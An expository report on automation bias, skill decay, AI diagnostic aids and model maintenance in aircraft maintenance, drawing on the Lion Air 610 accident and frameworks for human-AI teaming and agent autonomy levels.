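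The Dutch study has other limits besides its small sample and reliance on what people said. The employers reorganised the work when the new aircraft arrived, so the reorganisation may have caused some of the changes. The study didn't separate mechanical from avionics specialists, or quick work between flights from longer work in a hangar. The automation was also rule-based, so it gave no answer when its rules didn't cover the situation. A system based on machine learning might give a plausible answer instead, and the mechanic would have less warning to take over.

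NLR found no validated data on incidents caused by automation in maintenance, so its study can't show whether maintenance errors are more or less common on digital aircraft. Its literature review cites a consultancy's figure that technicians who were actively troubleshooting caused only 6% of the in-flight shutdowns traced to people. That share may be low because technicians spend little of their time troubleshooting, so it isn't good evidence that thinking for yourself is safer.

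### Learning that the computer can be wrong

NLR recommends that mechanics practise on realistic faults that the automation can't solve, sometimes without the complete fault isolation manual. It argues that telling mechanics about the computer's limitations isn't enough, and relies partly on experiments by Elin Bahner and colleagues in Berlin.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports an experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom was excluded for not following the procedure. The students ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something failed, a computer raised an alarm, named the fault and listed what to do. The students could also check the tanks, gas flows and other readings, and had learned to diagnose faults without the computer in a four-hour session.

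The researchers warned all the students that the computer could fail. For half of them, it also failed to report two of the ten faults during training. All the students then worked through 14 more faults. The computer handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| | Only warned | Warned and had experienced missed faults |
|---|---|---|
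| Readings requested per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to detect the first missed fault in time | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to detect the second missed fault in time | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters | About three-quarters |

At first, experience of a missed fault was much more effective than a warning. The difference had almost disappeared by the second missed fault, probably because everyone had experienced one by then. An airline would prefer its mechanics to get that experience in training.

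However, experiencing missed faults didn't help the students reject a wrong diagnosis. The students who rejected it had been checking 89% of the relevant readings when the computer was right, compared with 49% for those who followed it. More thorough checking may therefore help, but it isn't enough, since a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to disprove it.

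An earlier experiment by the same group had the opposite result. Students who had received false diagnoses during training checked later diagnoses more carefully, but didn't check the system more often when there was no alarm. People seem to learn to distrust the function that failed, not the whole computer.

NLR prefers training scenarios in which the automation has no answer, because these are more common than outright failures and because invented failures might leave mechanics with a lasting distrust of a system that is usually right. But practising without an answer may not teach a mechanic to question a confident recommendation to replace a healthy valve. Training should probably include some wrong recommendations as well. An airline could take these from its records of repairs that didn't fix the fault, so that the examples are realistic and mechanics see how rare they are.

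The concern about distrust is reasonable, because Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than good experiences with the computer did. A mechanic who sees five wrong recommendations in a week of training could easily overestimate how often they occur, so instructors should also tell trainees the real failure rate.

Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that simple practice can't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. The Berlin results suggest that training can reduce some of these errors, but the participants were students who used the computer for a few hours and had to attend to something else about once a minute. A mechanic may have more time to think,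 or may be under pressure to get an aircraft to the gate.

Relying on training alone would therefore be unwise. NLR reports positive results with computer aids that provide information for a decision without recommending one. If the system displayed its readings beside its diagnosis, mechanics would regain some of the information they had on the older aircraft and keep the computer's help.

### Practising skills that are rarely needed

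Mechanics may know that the computer can be wrong and still have forgotten how to find a fault without it. In *Counteracting skill decay* (2014), psychologists Annette Kluge and Barbara Frank tested four kinds of short refresher session for procedures people seldom use. They ran two experiments, each with 68 participants, on a simulated process plant. Practising the plant's start-up helped people retain the skill, as did performing it once as a demonstration, though the demonstration required more mental effort. Exercises on the steps, without running the plant, helped people remember the procedure, but their ability to carry it out still declined somewhat.

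Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, followed this with three larger experiments. In each, 80 engineering students learned to start up a simulated waste-water plant. A week later they received one of three refreshers or none:

- **Practice:** They started the plant four times and could use the manual.
- **Skill test:** They had one attempt, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them.
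- **Symbolic rehearsal:** They put the steps in order, filled in missing ones and looked for errors, but didn't run the plant.

In the third week they had to start the plant without help. The table shows the average number of mistakes as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Refresher | Steps in a fixed order | Later steps depend on a reading | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | 26% | 35% | 35% |
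| Skill test | 39% | 60% | 48% |
| Symbolic rehearsal | 42% | 60% | 43% |
| None | 53% | 67% | 64% |

Practice led to the fewest mistakes in all three tasks, although its advantage over the skill test was statistically significant only in the middle task and in the three combined. Overall, any refresher was better than none. Frank and Kluge still suggest that a skill test may be the most worthwhile choice for some companies, because it takes less time. In aircraft maintenance, avoiding mistakes is probably worth the extra time that practice takes.

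The middle column is the most relevant to troubleshooting, where each step depends on what the last one revealed. Refreshers were least successful there, and taken together they didn't significantly reduce mistakes compared with no refresher. On average, students who had only rehearsed the steps produced less than one litre of purified gas, compared with 19 litres for students with no refresher, 106 after practice and 160 after a skill test.

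NLR suggests that mechanics can benefit from solving a case on paper and discussing it with colleagues. The poor results for rehearsal are a reason for caution, but they don't refute this, since discussing an unfamiliar fault requires more reasoning than putting known steps in order. A simple simulator might be a good compromise. *Automation* explains that training equipment can prompt the same thinking as the real equipment even if it looks quite different. To practise finding a stuck valve, a mechanic needs readings that respond correctly to each test, not a perfect copy of the aircraft.

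These experiments used beginners and gaps of a few weeks, but an experienced mechanic may go years without seeing a particular fault. Experience may also affect which refresher works best. Ruhr University Bochum (2022), summarising a later research review, reports that less experienced employees benefit more from practical exercises than from mental repetition alone. Even watching a video can help people recall a skill, so a short session may be enough for someone who has diagnosed many similar faults.

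The licensing system doesn't necessarily ensure that mechanics practise diagnosing faults without the computer's help. According to *Towards new educational standards for aircraft maintenance*, European rules for a basic licence rely on length of experience and multiple-choice exams. A trainee could spend years on digital aircraft and diagnose very few faults independently. The industry and regulators are considering training based on demonstrated competence, which could include diagnosing a fault without the computer's recommendation.

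### Augmented reality

Augmented reality (AR) displays instructions over a person's view of the equipment. It can guide a task in more detail than a health management system, for example by showing which bolt to tighten next. *Enhancing performance in bolt torque tightening using a connected torque wrench* (2025) compared paper instructions with AR combined with a wrench connected to the system. The average time fell from 623 to 339 seconds. Of the 34 participants, 23 made a mistake with paper and none did with the new equipment. Participants also reported a lower workload with the new equipment.

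This is a large improvement, but AR may not account for all of it, because the wrench changed too. The task was also well suited to guidance, since the correct bolts and tightness were known in advance. The experiment doesn't show how well AR would help someone find out why a bolt keeps coming loose.

A study of working professionals had a more mixed result. In *Multi-Camera AR Guidance System for Surgical Instrument Handling and Assembly* (2026), 29 operating-theatre nurses assembled instruments during simulated knee surgery, using AR for one part and a paper manual for another. They were significantly faster with AR, but their error rates didn't differ significantly.

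*Toward a Full-Stack Framework for Industrial Augmented Reality* (2026), a research overview, reports that AR reduced time and errors in several controlled studies of assembly and maintenance. In training, AR improved speed and confidence more reliably than factual knowledge, and there is little evidence about how long the knowledge lasts. A mechanic who has become faster and more confident without understanding the system much better may be less inclined to question a wrong instruction.

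### Language models

Language models can help mechanics in a less directive way by finding information. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (2026) describes an assistant for the maintenance manual of the Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant parts of the manual and a language model uses them to write an answer. The paper cites an earlier assistant whose developer reported that it cut the time technicians spent searching manuals by 98%. However, searching the manual is only part of diagnosing a fault, and the earlier assistant searched only text, although mechanics often need diagrams and tables.

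With this kind of assistant, the mechanic still decides what to ask. If the mechanic instead describes the symptoms and asks what to replace, the model proposes the cause, as a health management system does, but it may answer even when the manual doesn't cover the problem. *DiagFlowBench* (2026) tests how models respond when someone, such as the mechanic whose hydraulics were already on, departs from the expected diagnostic procedure.

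Language models can do well on written questions about faults. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested people and models on problems with industrial equipment. People with experience of air-handling units correctly answered 43.8% of the questions about those units, and people with experience of chillers correctly answered 41.7% of the chiller questions. The best person scored 67.5% overall. Leading models solved many of the questions that the people couldn't. But *DiagnosticIQ* suggests that the models were better at recognising the vocabulary of faults than at reasoning about their causes. A written question also contains the relevant information, which a mechanic has to find on a real machine.

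*WIP* (2026), a study of electronics debugging, illustrates this difficulty. A student, Daniel, used a language model to find faults in his own circuits. It gave him accurate information about the hardware and increased his confidence, but he repeatedly had to correct its mistakes about the physical circuit. *WIP* describes this as an advantage because it kept Daniel in charge. The study had only one student and measured success only by his own confidence and the time he spent, so it can't show whether this would happen generally. A student who knew less might have missed the mistakes and followed the model's advice.

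*Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) reviews earlier research in which language models gave plausible but wrong technical answers and struggled when several errors occurred together. Combined faults were also the main weakness of the rule-based systems on the NH90 and 787. The studies the paper cites for the language models' problems date from 2024, and newer models may do better.

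### Beginners and experts

Correct guidance may help beginners most, because they have more to gain from being told what to do. Experts should cope better with wrong guidance. NLR cites research in which people who performed a task better without automation also found it easier to identify and correct the automation's failures. However, experts are also subject to automation bias, so this advantage isn't guaranteed.

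The newer studies provide little direct evidence on this. The nurses' experience ranged from six months to 32 years, but an average improvement in speed doesn't show who benefited most. A better test would give beginners and experienced mechanics the same faults, make some of the guidance wrong, and record incorrect repairs as well as repair time.

Such a test would also need to follow the beginners for long enough to see whether they became experts. *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception* (2026), a study of people who maintain computer systems, found that AI let them complete advanced tasks without the usual practice, troubleshooting and learning from mistakes. The researchers warn of a long-term "learning debt". AI also raised expectations of productivity, and those expectations left out the work of checking its answers. If airlines made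 the same mistake, they might shorten the time allowed for each repair even though mechanics needed extra time to check the computer's diagnosis.

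## Maintaining the automation itself

A mechanic who relies on a computer to identify a stuck valve also depends on the people who maintain the computer. Its sensors have to be accurate, its software has to match the approved version, and its tests have to catch the faults they are meant to catch. Someone also has to keep good records of faults and repairs, because later diagnoses and predictions use them.

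Gauges on older aircraft needed calibration too, but an inaccurate gauge mainly misled the person reading it. On an automated aircraft, one sensor may send data to several computers, some of which move the flight controls.

### Lion Air 610: a misaligned sensor

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea soon after leaving Jakarta. World of Aviation (2019) reports that all 181 passengers and eight crew died. The aircraft was almost new, with 895 flying hours.

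The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigators, traces the fault to an angle-of-attack sensor, a vane on the side of the forward fuselage that turns to line up with the airflow. Inside the sensor, two resolvers each measure how far the vane has turned. One sends its measurement to the computer that warns of a stall, and the other to the computer that calculates speed and altitude, which also passes the angle to the flight controls. The 737 MAX has one sensor on each side. Neither had scheduled maintenance, so mechanics examined a sensor only when a fault appeared.

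The original left sensor had a wiring fault that made one resolver fail in the cold, so the captain's speed and altitude readings disappeared at cruising height, but tests on the ground could still pass. On 26 October a mechanic in Manado ran a self-test, which passed, then erased the fault message and released the aircraft. A mechanic in Denpasar did much the same the next day. When the aircraft returned to Manado, the self-test failed, then passed after the mechanic reset some circuit breakers. The manual also called for wiring checks, but the mechanic skipped them because of rain and the danger of lightning.

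On 28 October a mechanic in Denpasar replaced the sensor. This was the right repair for the original fault, but the replacement was misaligned by about 21 degrees.

Xtra Aerospace, a repair company in Florida, had fitted a new vane to the replacement sensor a year earlier and recalibrated it. The company's measuring instrument had a switch that could be set to "absolute", which displayed the true angle, or "relative", which subtracted a fixed amount from it. Investigators showed that a technician who calibrated a sensor with the switch on "relative" could give both resolvers the same error. The final workshop tests wouldn't reveal the error if the technician used the same instrument at the same setting. Comparing the two resolvers wouldn't reveal it either, since they would agree.

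KNKT concluded that this company had most likely miscalibrated the sensor. The company had no written instructions for using the instrument, and the local office of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had accepted the instrument as equivalent to the one in the sensor's manual.

The maintenance manual required a test after installation, which gave the mechanic in Denpasar one more chance to find the error. The recommended test equipment wasn't available, so the mechanic used an approved alternative, which was to move the vane to its top, middle and bottom positions and read the angle on the stall-warning computer each time. The mechanic described the result as satisfactory but didn't write down the readings, although the maintenance company's procedures required it. The mechanic later gave investigators photographs of the test, but they turned out to show a different aircraft's computer.

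Boeing and American investigators tried the same method on a sensor they had deliberately misaligned by 33 degrees. With the vane in the middle, the computer displayed −31.9 degrees, far outside the limit of 5 degrees either side of zero. The method can detect such a misalignment, but without the readings from Denpasar, nobody can tell what happened there.

A further computer check in Denpasar showed no current faults. The old sensor had failed in a way that the computers could detect, so they rejected its data and displayed warning flags. The new one had sound wiring and gave a steady signal within the normal range, but the angle it reported was wrong.

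### From a wrong angle to a flight-control problem

On the next flight, from Denpasar to Jakarta, the captain's control column began vibrating at take-off to warn of a stall, and it kept vibrating throughout the flight. The two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. After the pilots retracted the flaps, the nose repeatedly pitched down.

The cause was a function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added because the MAX's larger engines affected its handling at high angles of attack. If the angle seemed too high while the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. It used only one of the two sensors on any flight. The pilots could counter it with electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser, but MCAS could act again five seconds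 later.

The crew took about 3 minutes and 40 seconds to find a remedy, which was to cut off the electric trim and adjust the stabiliser with a hand wheel. They flew on to Jakarta. In the aircraft's log, the captain reported one warning light and the disagreements in speed and altitude, but not the stall warning, the nose-down movements or the use of the cut-off switches.

The mechanic in Jakarta therefore received what looked like an instrument problem. They flushed part of the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, ran tests that passed and released the aircraft. The mechanic omitted a leak test, but the complete procedure in the fault isolation manual wouldn't have found the fault either, because it called for a visual inspection of the angle-of-attack sensor, not a measurement of its angle.

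A warning that the two sensors disagreed might have helped. Boeing specified this alert for every MAX, but the delivered software activated it only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20% of airlines had, but Lion Air hadn't. Boeing discovered the discrepancy in 2017, decided it didn't affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. Pilots who knew the alert from earlier 737s could reasonably have taken its absence as evidence that the sensors agreed.

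KNKT believes that the alert would have led the mechanic to measure the sensor's angle. This is plausible but not certain, because the manual's procedure for that alert, as KNKT describes it, starts with a search for related fault messages. A sensor whose readings are wrong but within range may not produce any.

The next morning, the crew of flight 610 had the same problem. The captain controlled the altitude by repeatedly trimming the nose up, then handed over to the first officer without explaining how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too little, and the force needed on the control column rose above 100 pounds, exceeding the regulatory limit of 75. The pilots had not been told in their manuals or training that MCAS existed.

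Without MCAS, the same sensor would still have caused a false stall warning and misleading readings, which can be dangerous, but pilots had dealt with similar problems before. Boeing knew of 27 stall-warning activations during or shortly after take-off on 737s between 2001 and 2018. The crews turned back in 18 cases, diverted in three and continued in five, including the flight from Denpasar. MCAS also let the wrong angle reading move the stabiliser, so an error in a workshop left pilots struggling to control the aircraft.

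### The share of design and regulation

MCAS could depend on one sensor because Boeing had classified unintended MCAS activation as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous". A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours, but a hazardous one no more than once in 10 million. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had flown about 500,000 hours, which amounts to a million hours of sensor use because each aircraft has two sensors. One failure in a million hours meets the limit for a major failure but not for a hazardous one. This failure rate is very rough because it is based on a single failure, and the same sensor had a lower failure rate on other aircraft.

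The classification relied on the assumption that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. Boeing tested this assumption in a simulator with a stabiliser movement of 0.6 degrees, the original limit for MCAS. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, so two uncorrected activations could push the stabiliser to its full nose-down position. Boeing didn't simulate the larger movement or repeated activations caused by a faulty sensor.

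Boeing told FAA flight-test staff about the new limit but didn't update its safety assessment of the stabiliser system, so the FAA's flight-control specialists may not have known about the change. KNKT also concluded that the FAA had not sufficiently supervised Boeing's delegated certification work.

The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2019) reports that investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, regulatory lapses and false assumptions about pilots. After the crash, Boeing changed how the sensors feed information to the cockpit and improved its manuals and training. A proper installation test would probably have prevented this accident. But sensors sometimes give wrong readings even when mechanics are careful, and the designers should have prevented one wrong reading from repeatedly pushing the nose down. The design and its approval therefore seem to be the larger cause.

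### Records that later diagnoses use

The mechanics could also have had better information about the original fault. The aircraft's onboard maintenance system had recorded an out-of-range angle-of-attack signal on 9 October, 17 days before the first mechanic in Manado dealt with the missing readings. But the maintenance company looked for recurring problems only in the written log. By 27 October the log contained two reports of missing speed and altitude readings, although the flight recorder showed that the readings had disappeared three times. The airline classed a fault as repetitive when it occurred for the second time in 30 days, but its maintenance company did so only at the third.

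The log pages that investigators received also contained no fault codes. With a code, a mechanic can go straight to the right procedure in the electronic manual. Without one, a search for "IAS flag" (a missing airspeed reading) returned 292 possible faults and 295 tasks.

Experienced mechanics can sometimes make up for poor records by talking to the crew, but a predictive model can't, so missing reports will affect its predictions, perhaps without anyone noticing.

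### What machine learning adds

A sensor that is 21 degrees out fails to meet a specification, so somebody can measure the error and correct it. A machine-learning model fitted to past data can drift, meaning that it becomes less accurate without any change to its software, because the aircraft or the way the airline uses it has changed.

Suppose a model uses data from flights in a cool climate to predict when hot-air valves will stick. If the airline moves its aircraft to hot, dusty routes, healthy valves may open more slowly, and the model may flag them as worn. Or the manufacturer may introduce a redesigned valve that wears differently and doesn't show the old signs of failure.

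An updated model may be more accurate on average but miss a kind of failure that the old version detected. It produces no fault message when this happens, because the software is working as its developers built it.

To monitor the model, the airline has to keep records of the sensor readings, the model's predictions and what mechanics later found. It also has to record which version of the model made each prediction, so that results from different versions are not mixed together.

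Some changes are much easier to detect than others. Suppose the airline makes 10,000 flights a month and the model gives a false alarm on 1% of them. That is about 100 false alarms a month, and chance will usually move the total by about 10 either way. A month with 150 would be strong evidence that something had changed.

Missed faults are harder to count. If 1 flight in 1,000 has a fault, there will be about 10 faults in the month. A model that catches 95% of them will miss two or more in roughly one month in 12 by chance. If its detection rate falls to 80%, it will still miss fewer than two in over a third of months. The airline could therefore use a considerably worse model for many months before it had good evidence of the decline.

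Engineers then have to find out whether the valves, the sensors or the model caused the change. If the extra alarms all come from one aircraft, its sensor is a likely cause. If they come from every aircraft with the redesigned valve, the model probably lacks suitable data. A separate gauge can help, as it would with an ordinary fault.

Correcting the model may require a new threshold, new data or retraining (fitting the model again). Retraining would be the wrong response to a misaligned sensor, because the new model would treat the wrong angle as normal. Retraining may also have to wait for data. A redesigned valve has no failure history at first, so the airline might need to return to scheduled inspections until it has enough.

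Before a changed model is re-approved for use, engineers can test it on past cases, including rare and serious faults, and run it beside the old version without acting on its output. They also need a way to restore the old version. The amount of testing needed should depend on what the model is allowed to do. A model that prompts extra inspections needs less testing than one that lets mechanics skip them. MCAS shows the danger of relying on an earlier assessment after a change, because its larger stabiliser movement undermined assumptions behind that assessment.

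### Maintainers who guide the model

The mechanics in the Dutch study mostly followed the computer's advice. Maintainers of a model also guide it, because their findings determine how specialists correct it.

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) examines how this might work in the chassis division of a German car manufacturer and the customer service division of a pump maker.

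At the car plant, the system issued a warning when a sensor reading crossed a threshold. Operators had to inspect the equipment after each warning, but so many warnings were false that operators began to collect them and deal with the urgent ones first. When a warning proved false, or a machine broke down without one, operators and specialists considered whether to change the thresholds. The project's staff expected machine learning to replace some of this manual work.

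The pump maker already used machine learning to find unusual readings. Service technicians and data analysts investigated these together, and once they understood the cause of a reading, they could add a rule to the company's ordinary monitoring software. When that rule triggered an alarm, staff could see why.

From these cases and earlier research, Herrmann describes ten patterns for organising predictive maintenance:

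| Pattern | What people do | Effect on the system's upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled workflow | Approve each step the AI starts, or check its warnings first | Checking first exposes more false alarms |
| Central control | Let a few "key users" make changes | Changes are consistent, but key users may not know the machine well |
| Improvement from below | Let operators try changes, then decide as a team | Uses local knowledge, but decisions can be hard to trace |
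| Combination with ordinary software | Turn AI findings into written rules | Staff can understand and adjust the rules |
| Shared explanation | Have analysts and technicians interpret warnings together | Helps separate faults from rare but normal events |
| Organisational learning | Pass findings to other departments | Designers may be able to remove the cause |
| Discussion among specialists | Meet to decide whether and when to repair | Later shifts can see the reasons |
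| AI as teammate | Include the AI in meetings but keep the final decision | The AI may propose changes to the rules |
| AI as tool | Let one operator interpret the output | Takes little effort, but produces little feedback |
| AI as sparring partner | Solve the problem first, then compare answers | Can reveal mistakes by either side |

The last three come mainly from the literature, and several of the others were options staff discussed, not established practices. The study didn't measure whether any pattern reduced breakdowns, and it presents them as possible variations, not best practice.

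The second and third patterns reflect a disagreement at the car plant. Managers worried that operators would alter the thresholds to give themselves less work, so they considered restricting changes to key users. Operators replied that key users might be overburdened and too far removed from the machines. Both concerns are reasonable, so a sensible compromise for an aircraft would be to let any mechanic propose a change and test it on past cases, but to require approval before it affects real maintenance.

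### When the feedback is wrong

A model's warnings influence which parts mechanics inspect, and therefore which results can be used to correct the model. Suppose it gives 100 warnings, and 40 of them point to real faults. Mechanics have time to inspect only the 50 that look most urgent, and they find 25 faults. The 50 warnings they don't inspect include the other 15 faults.

If the mechanics enter those 50 as false alarms, only 25% of warnings will appear to be real. If engineers then retrain the model on these records, 15 faulty valves will be labeled as healthy. The model may then give fewer warnings about similar valves, so mechanics will inspect fewer of them and have fewer chances to discover the mistake. If the mechanics leave the 50 out of the records, half the warnings will appear to be real, which makes the model look better than it is.

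The airline can partly remedy this by inspecting a random sample of the warnings that mechanics would otherwise ignore. Checking ten of the 50 would reveal three faults on average, from which the airline would estimate about 15 in total, although one small sample could be well off. Mechanics also need to inspect some valves that produced no warning, because otherwise the airline will learn about missed faults only when something breaks.

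Feedback can also be too favourable, as when a mechanic replaces a valve on the model's advice and marks the warning as correct without testing the old valve. The form should therefore ask what the mechanic measured as well as whether the warning was right. In Denpasar, three recorded angles would have been much more useful than a statement that the test was satisfactory.

### Who can do the work

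Few people know both the equipment and the model well enough to do all this alone. A mechanic can tell whether a valve is worn, and a data analyst can tell which readings led to the warning. At the pump maker, the technicians learned more about data and the analysts learned more about pumps by working together. Managers also have to allow time for this work, which is easy to overlook when the system is meant to save time. Herrmann notes that small and medium-sized companies mostly lack these specialists and have to find them elsewhere.

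The easiest option for a company is to leave improvement to the supplier and install new versions as they arrive. The supplier may also have data from many customers and can keep their software consistent. But if only the supplier can inspect the model, an airline that suddenly gets more warnings can't easily tell whether its valves or the latest update caused them. Its mechanics can report a wrong warning but may never learn the reason for it, and they may wait a long time for a correction. The missing alert on the 737 MAX was a fault in ordinary software, but it put airlines in much the same position, because Boeing knew about the problem and decided when to fix it.

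Manufacturer control can work better than this. Many of the pump maker's customers prefer to have its service team monitor their pumps. Its technicians and analysts discuss problems with those customers, and the analysts meet the developers every week. An airline that depends on a supplier's model could ask for similar contact, along with a list of changes in each version, the readings behind each warning, and a way to test updates on the airline's own past faults.

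## From supervising automation to collaborating with AI

A mechanic who reports a wrong warning helps engineers correct the model but may wait months for the new version. In human-AI teaming, a person and an AI system share a task and adapt to each other while doing it, so adjustments must happen much faster. For instance, if the mechanic finds a corroded connector near a sticking valve, the AI system immediately revises its diagnosis and suggests a different test. Companies also use "collaboration" when a person only watches a machine and occasionally approves something, so the term should apply only under certain conditions.

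### What collaboration requires

Much of the thinking on this is older than today's AI. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from how people coordinate with each other, then considered what a machine would have to do to join in. They identified four requirements:

- **Agreement:** everyone intends to work towards a shared goal and to keep the coordination going. Klein and colleagues call this the Basic Compact.
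- **Predictability:** each can anticipate what the others will do.
- **Directability:** each can change what the others are doing as conditions change.
- **Common ground:** they share enough knowledge and assumptions to understand each other's messages.

The agreement is usually unspoken. People may have to put the joint goal ahead of their own short-term ones, and anyone who drops out has to warn the rest. A driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the hazard lights so that other drivers stop expecting normal behaviour. A diagnostic computer that has lost its pressure sensor should signal that it can no longer assess the valve, instead of leaving its last diagnosis on the screen.

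Common ground depends on two-way communication. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on the staff's shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one officer had noticed it, so he called to check. Similarly, if a maintenance computer records a message as read because the mechanic closed it, the record doesn't show whether the mechanic actually read it.

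Machines can become harder to predict as they improve. People on a team learn to predict one another by working together for a long time, but a computer that adapts to its user may be harder to predict than a fixed one. If the computer learned that one mechanic likes to check the wiring first and reordered its tests, the mechanic might no longer know when it was about to move the valve.

People should also be able to redirect a machine without reprogramming it. Klein and colleagues suggest using policies, which are rules that people can change while the system is running. An airline might let the computer order parts that cost less than $1,000, then withdraw this permission if it orders badly. The computer can also redirect the mechanic, for example by requesting a measurement before the old valve comes off. They can direct each other without having equal authority, since the mechanic may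 refuse.

The clearest difference between collaboration and supervision is that collaborators can reassign work during the task. Automation that compensates for ice on an aircraft's wings can hide the problem from the crew until it nears the limit of its authority. A collaborating system would signal early that it was having difficulty compensating, so that the pilots could take on part of the job. Such signals are difficult to design because a warning with a fixed threshold often comes too late, or too early and too often.

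Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, put interdependence at the centre of design. Besides deciding who does each part of a job, designers have to work out what each party needs from the other while doing it. Some of this dependence is unavoidable, since a diagnostic computer can't fit a valve. Some is optional, as when a mechanic could find the fault alone but would find it faster with the valve's history. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had already argued that people must be able to see what a machine is doing and redirect it. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, developed interdependence into a design method. Applied to the valve, the needs might look like this:

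| | What the mechanic needs | What the computer needs |
|---|---|---|
| To observe | The readings behind the diagnosis | The mechanic's report of a corroded connector |
| To predict | Notice that the computer is about to move the valve | Notice that the mechanic is about to cut the power |
| To direct | A way to stop a test or rule out a cause | A way to request a measurement it can't take |

Most diagnostic computers in the earlier examples meet some of the needs in the middle column and few of those in the right column. These omissions can be dangerous as well as inefficient, because a valve that moves without warning could injure the mechanic's hand.

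All this coordination takes time, and Klein and colleagues include limiting the burden among their ten challenges. If a mechanic has to explain every step to the computer, a simple gauge may be the better tool.

"Ten Challenges for Making Automation a 'Team Player' in Joint Human-Agent Activity" (2004) argued that no existing or foreseeable machine could fully enter the kind of agreement people make with each other. At best, a future machine might take part as a young child or novice does. Language models have since made it much easier for people and computers to exchange information. But a model that replies fluently doesn't necessarily detect when it is reaching its limits, or change its later behaviour after agreeing to do so.

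### Who starts and who decides

People and AI can also work together without meeting all these conditions. Four common arrangements differ in who starts an exchange and who decides what happens:

| Arrangement | Who starts | Who decides | Example with the valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | Person | Person | The mechanic asks which faults could cause low pressure |
| Proposal and approval | AI | Person | The computer proposes a new valve and waits |
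| Task sharing | Either | Whoever has that part of the task, unless redirected | The mechanic checks the wiring while the computer compares past flights, and either can hand work to the other |
| Request for help | AI | AI, using the person's answer | The computer runs the diagnosis and asks the mechanic whether a connector is corroded |

Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify AI agents, which are programs that can plan and carry out a series of actions, by the role left to the user. From most to least involved, the roles are:

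1. **Operator:** directs every action.
2. **Collaborator:** plans and works alongside the agent, and can change or take over its work at any point.
3. **Consultant:** provides expertise and preferences while the agent leads.
4. **Approver:** responds only when the agent fails, reaches a risky state or needs permission.
5. **Observer:** can read the agent's activity logs and switch it off in an emergency, but can't otherwise take part.

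Feng and colleagues use "operator" more narrowly than usual, since a pilot who only monitors an autopilot is still operating the aircraft in the usual sense. Of the four arrangements, advice on request is closest to their operator role, task sharing corresponds to the collaborator, and a request for help corresponds to the consultant. Proposal and approval fits the approver only loosely, because the mechanic sees and approves every order, while Feng and colleagues' approver may hear nothing for hours. None of the four arrangements fits the observer.

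The names of levels can cause confusion because some scales describe the AI's role and others the user's. Both kinds appear in *Defining AI Agents* (2026). An AI acting as a consultant contributes only when a person calls on it, but a user acting as a consultant advises an agent that takes the initiative over long periods. A "consultant-level" system could therefore leave the person with most of the work or very little of it.

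Having an AI propose actions and a person approve them works only if the person has time to understand the proposals. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. An incident in December 2023 inspired the example. A controller with a high workload missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency.

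The imagined AI could be hard to work with even if its sequences were good. It might change its recommendation every few seconds, or present one that takes too long to understand. A controller might then stop reading the recommendations, or accept them without understanding them. Designers could reduce the frequent changes by having the AI keep its recommendation unless a new one is clearly better. Making recommendations quicker to understand is harder, because a full explanation also takes time to read.

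A system's risk depends on more than its user's role. Liu and colleagues assign the operator and collaborator roles to their low-risk tier, consultants and approvers to the middle tier, and observers to the high tier. But they also score other features, such as whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and one high score puts the system in the top tier. This is sensible for safety-critical work, because an AI that helps control an aircraft can cause a disaster even if a pilot works closely with it.

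### Robotaxis that request help

Driverless vehicles on public roads already request human help. Aurora's trucks contact a remote specialist in situations such as an unusual road closure. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), the specialist can only give information or advice, and the truck follows it only if it can find a safe way to do so. If nobody answers, the truck has to make itself safe, for example by pulling off the freeway.

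Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for its driverless taxis. Human remote agents don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request, an agent answers, and the car can use or reject the answer. Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey, from the same day, adds that the requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car keeps control while it waits and resolves most of its questions before anyone replies.

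Waymo's agent is a consultant in Feng and colleagues' sense. The agent joins in the middle of a trip and knows little about what led up to the request, which would be a serious problem if the agent had to take over in an emergency. Waymo avoids this problem by making the car responsible for preventing collisions. But full collaboration requires each side to be able to direct the other, and the agent can't redirect the car unless the car requests help.

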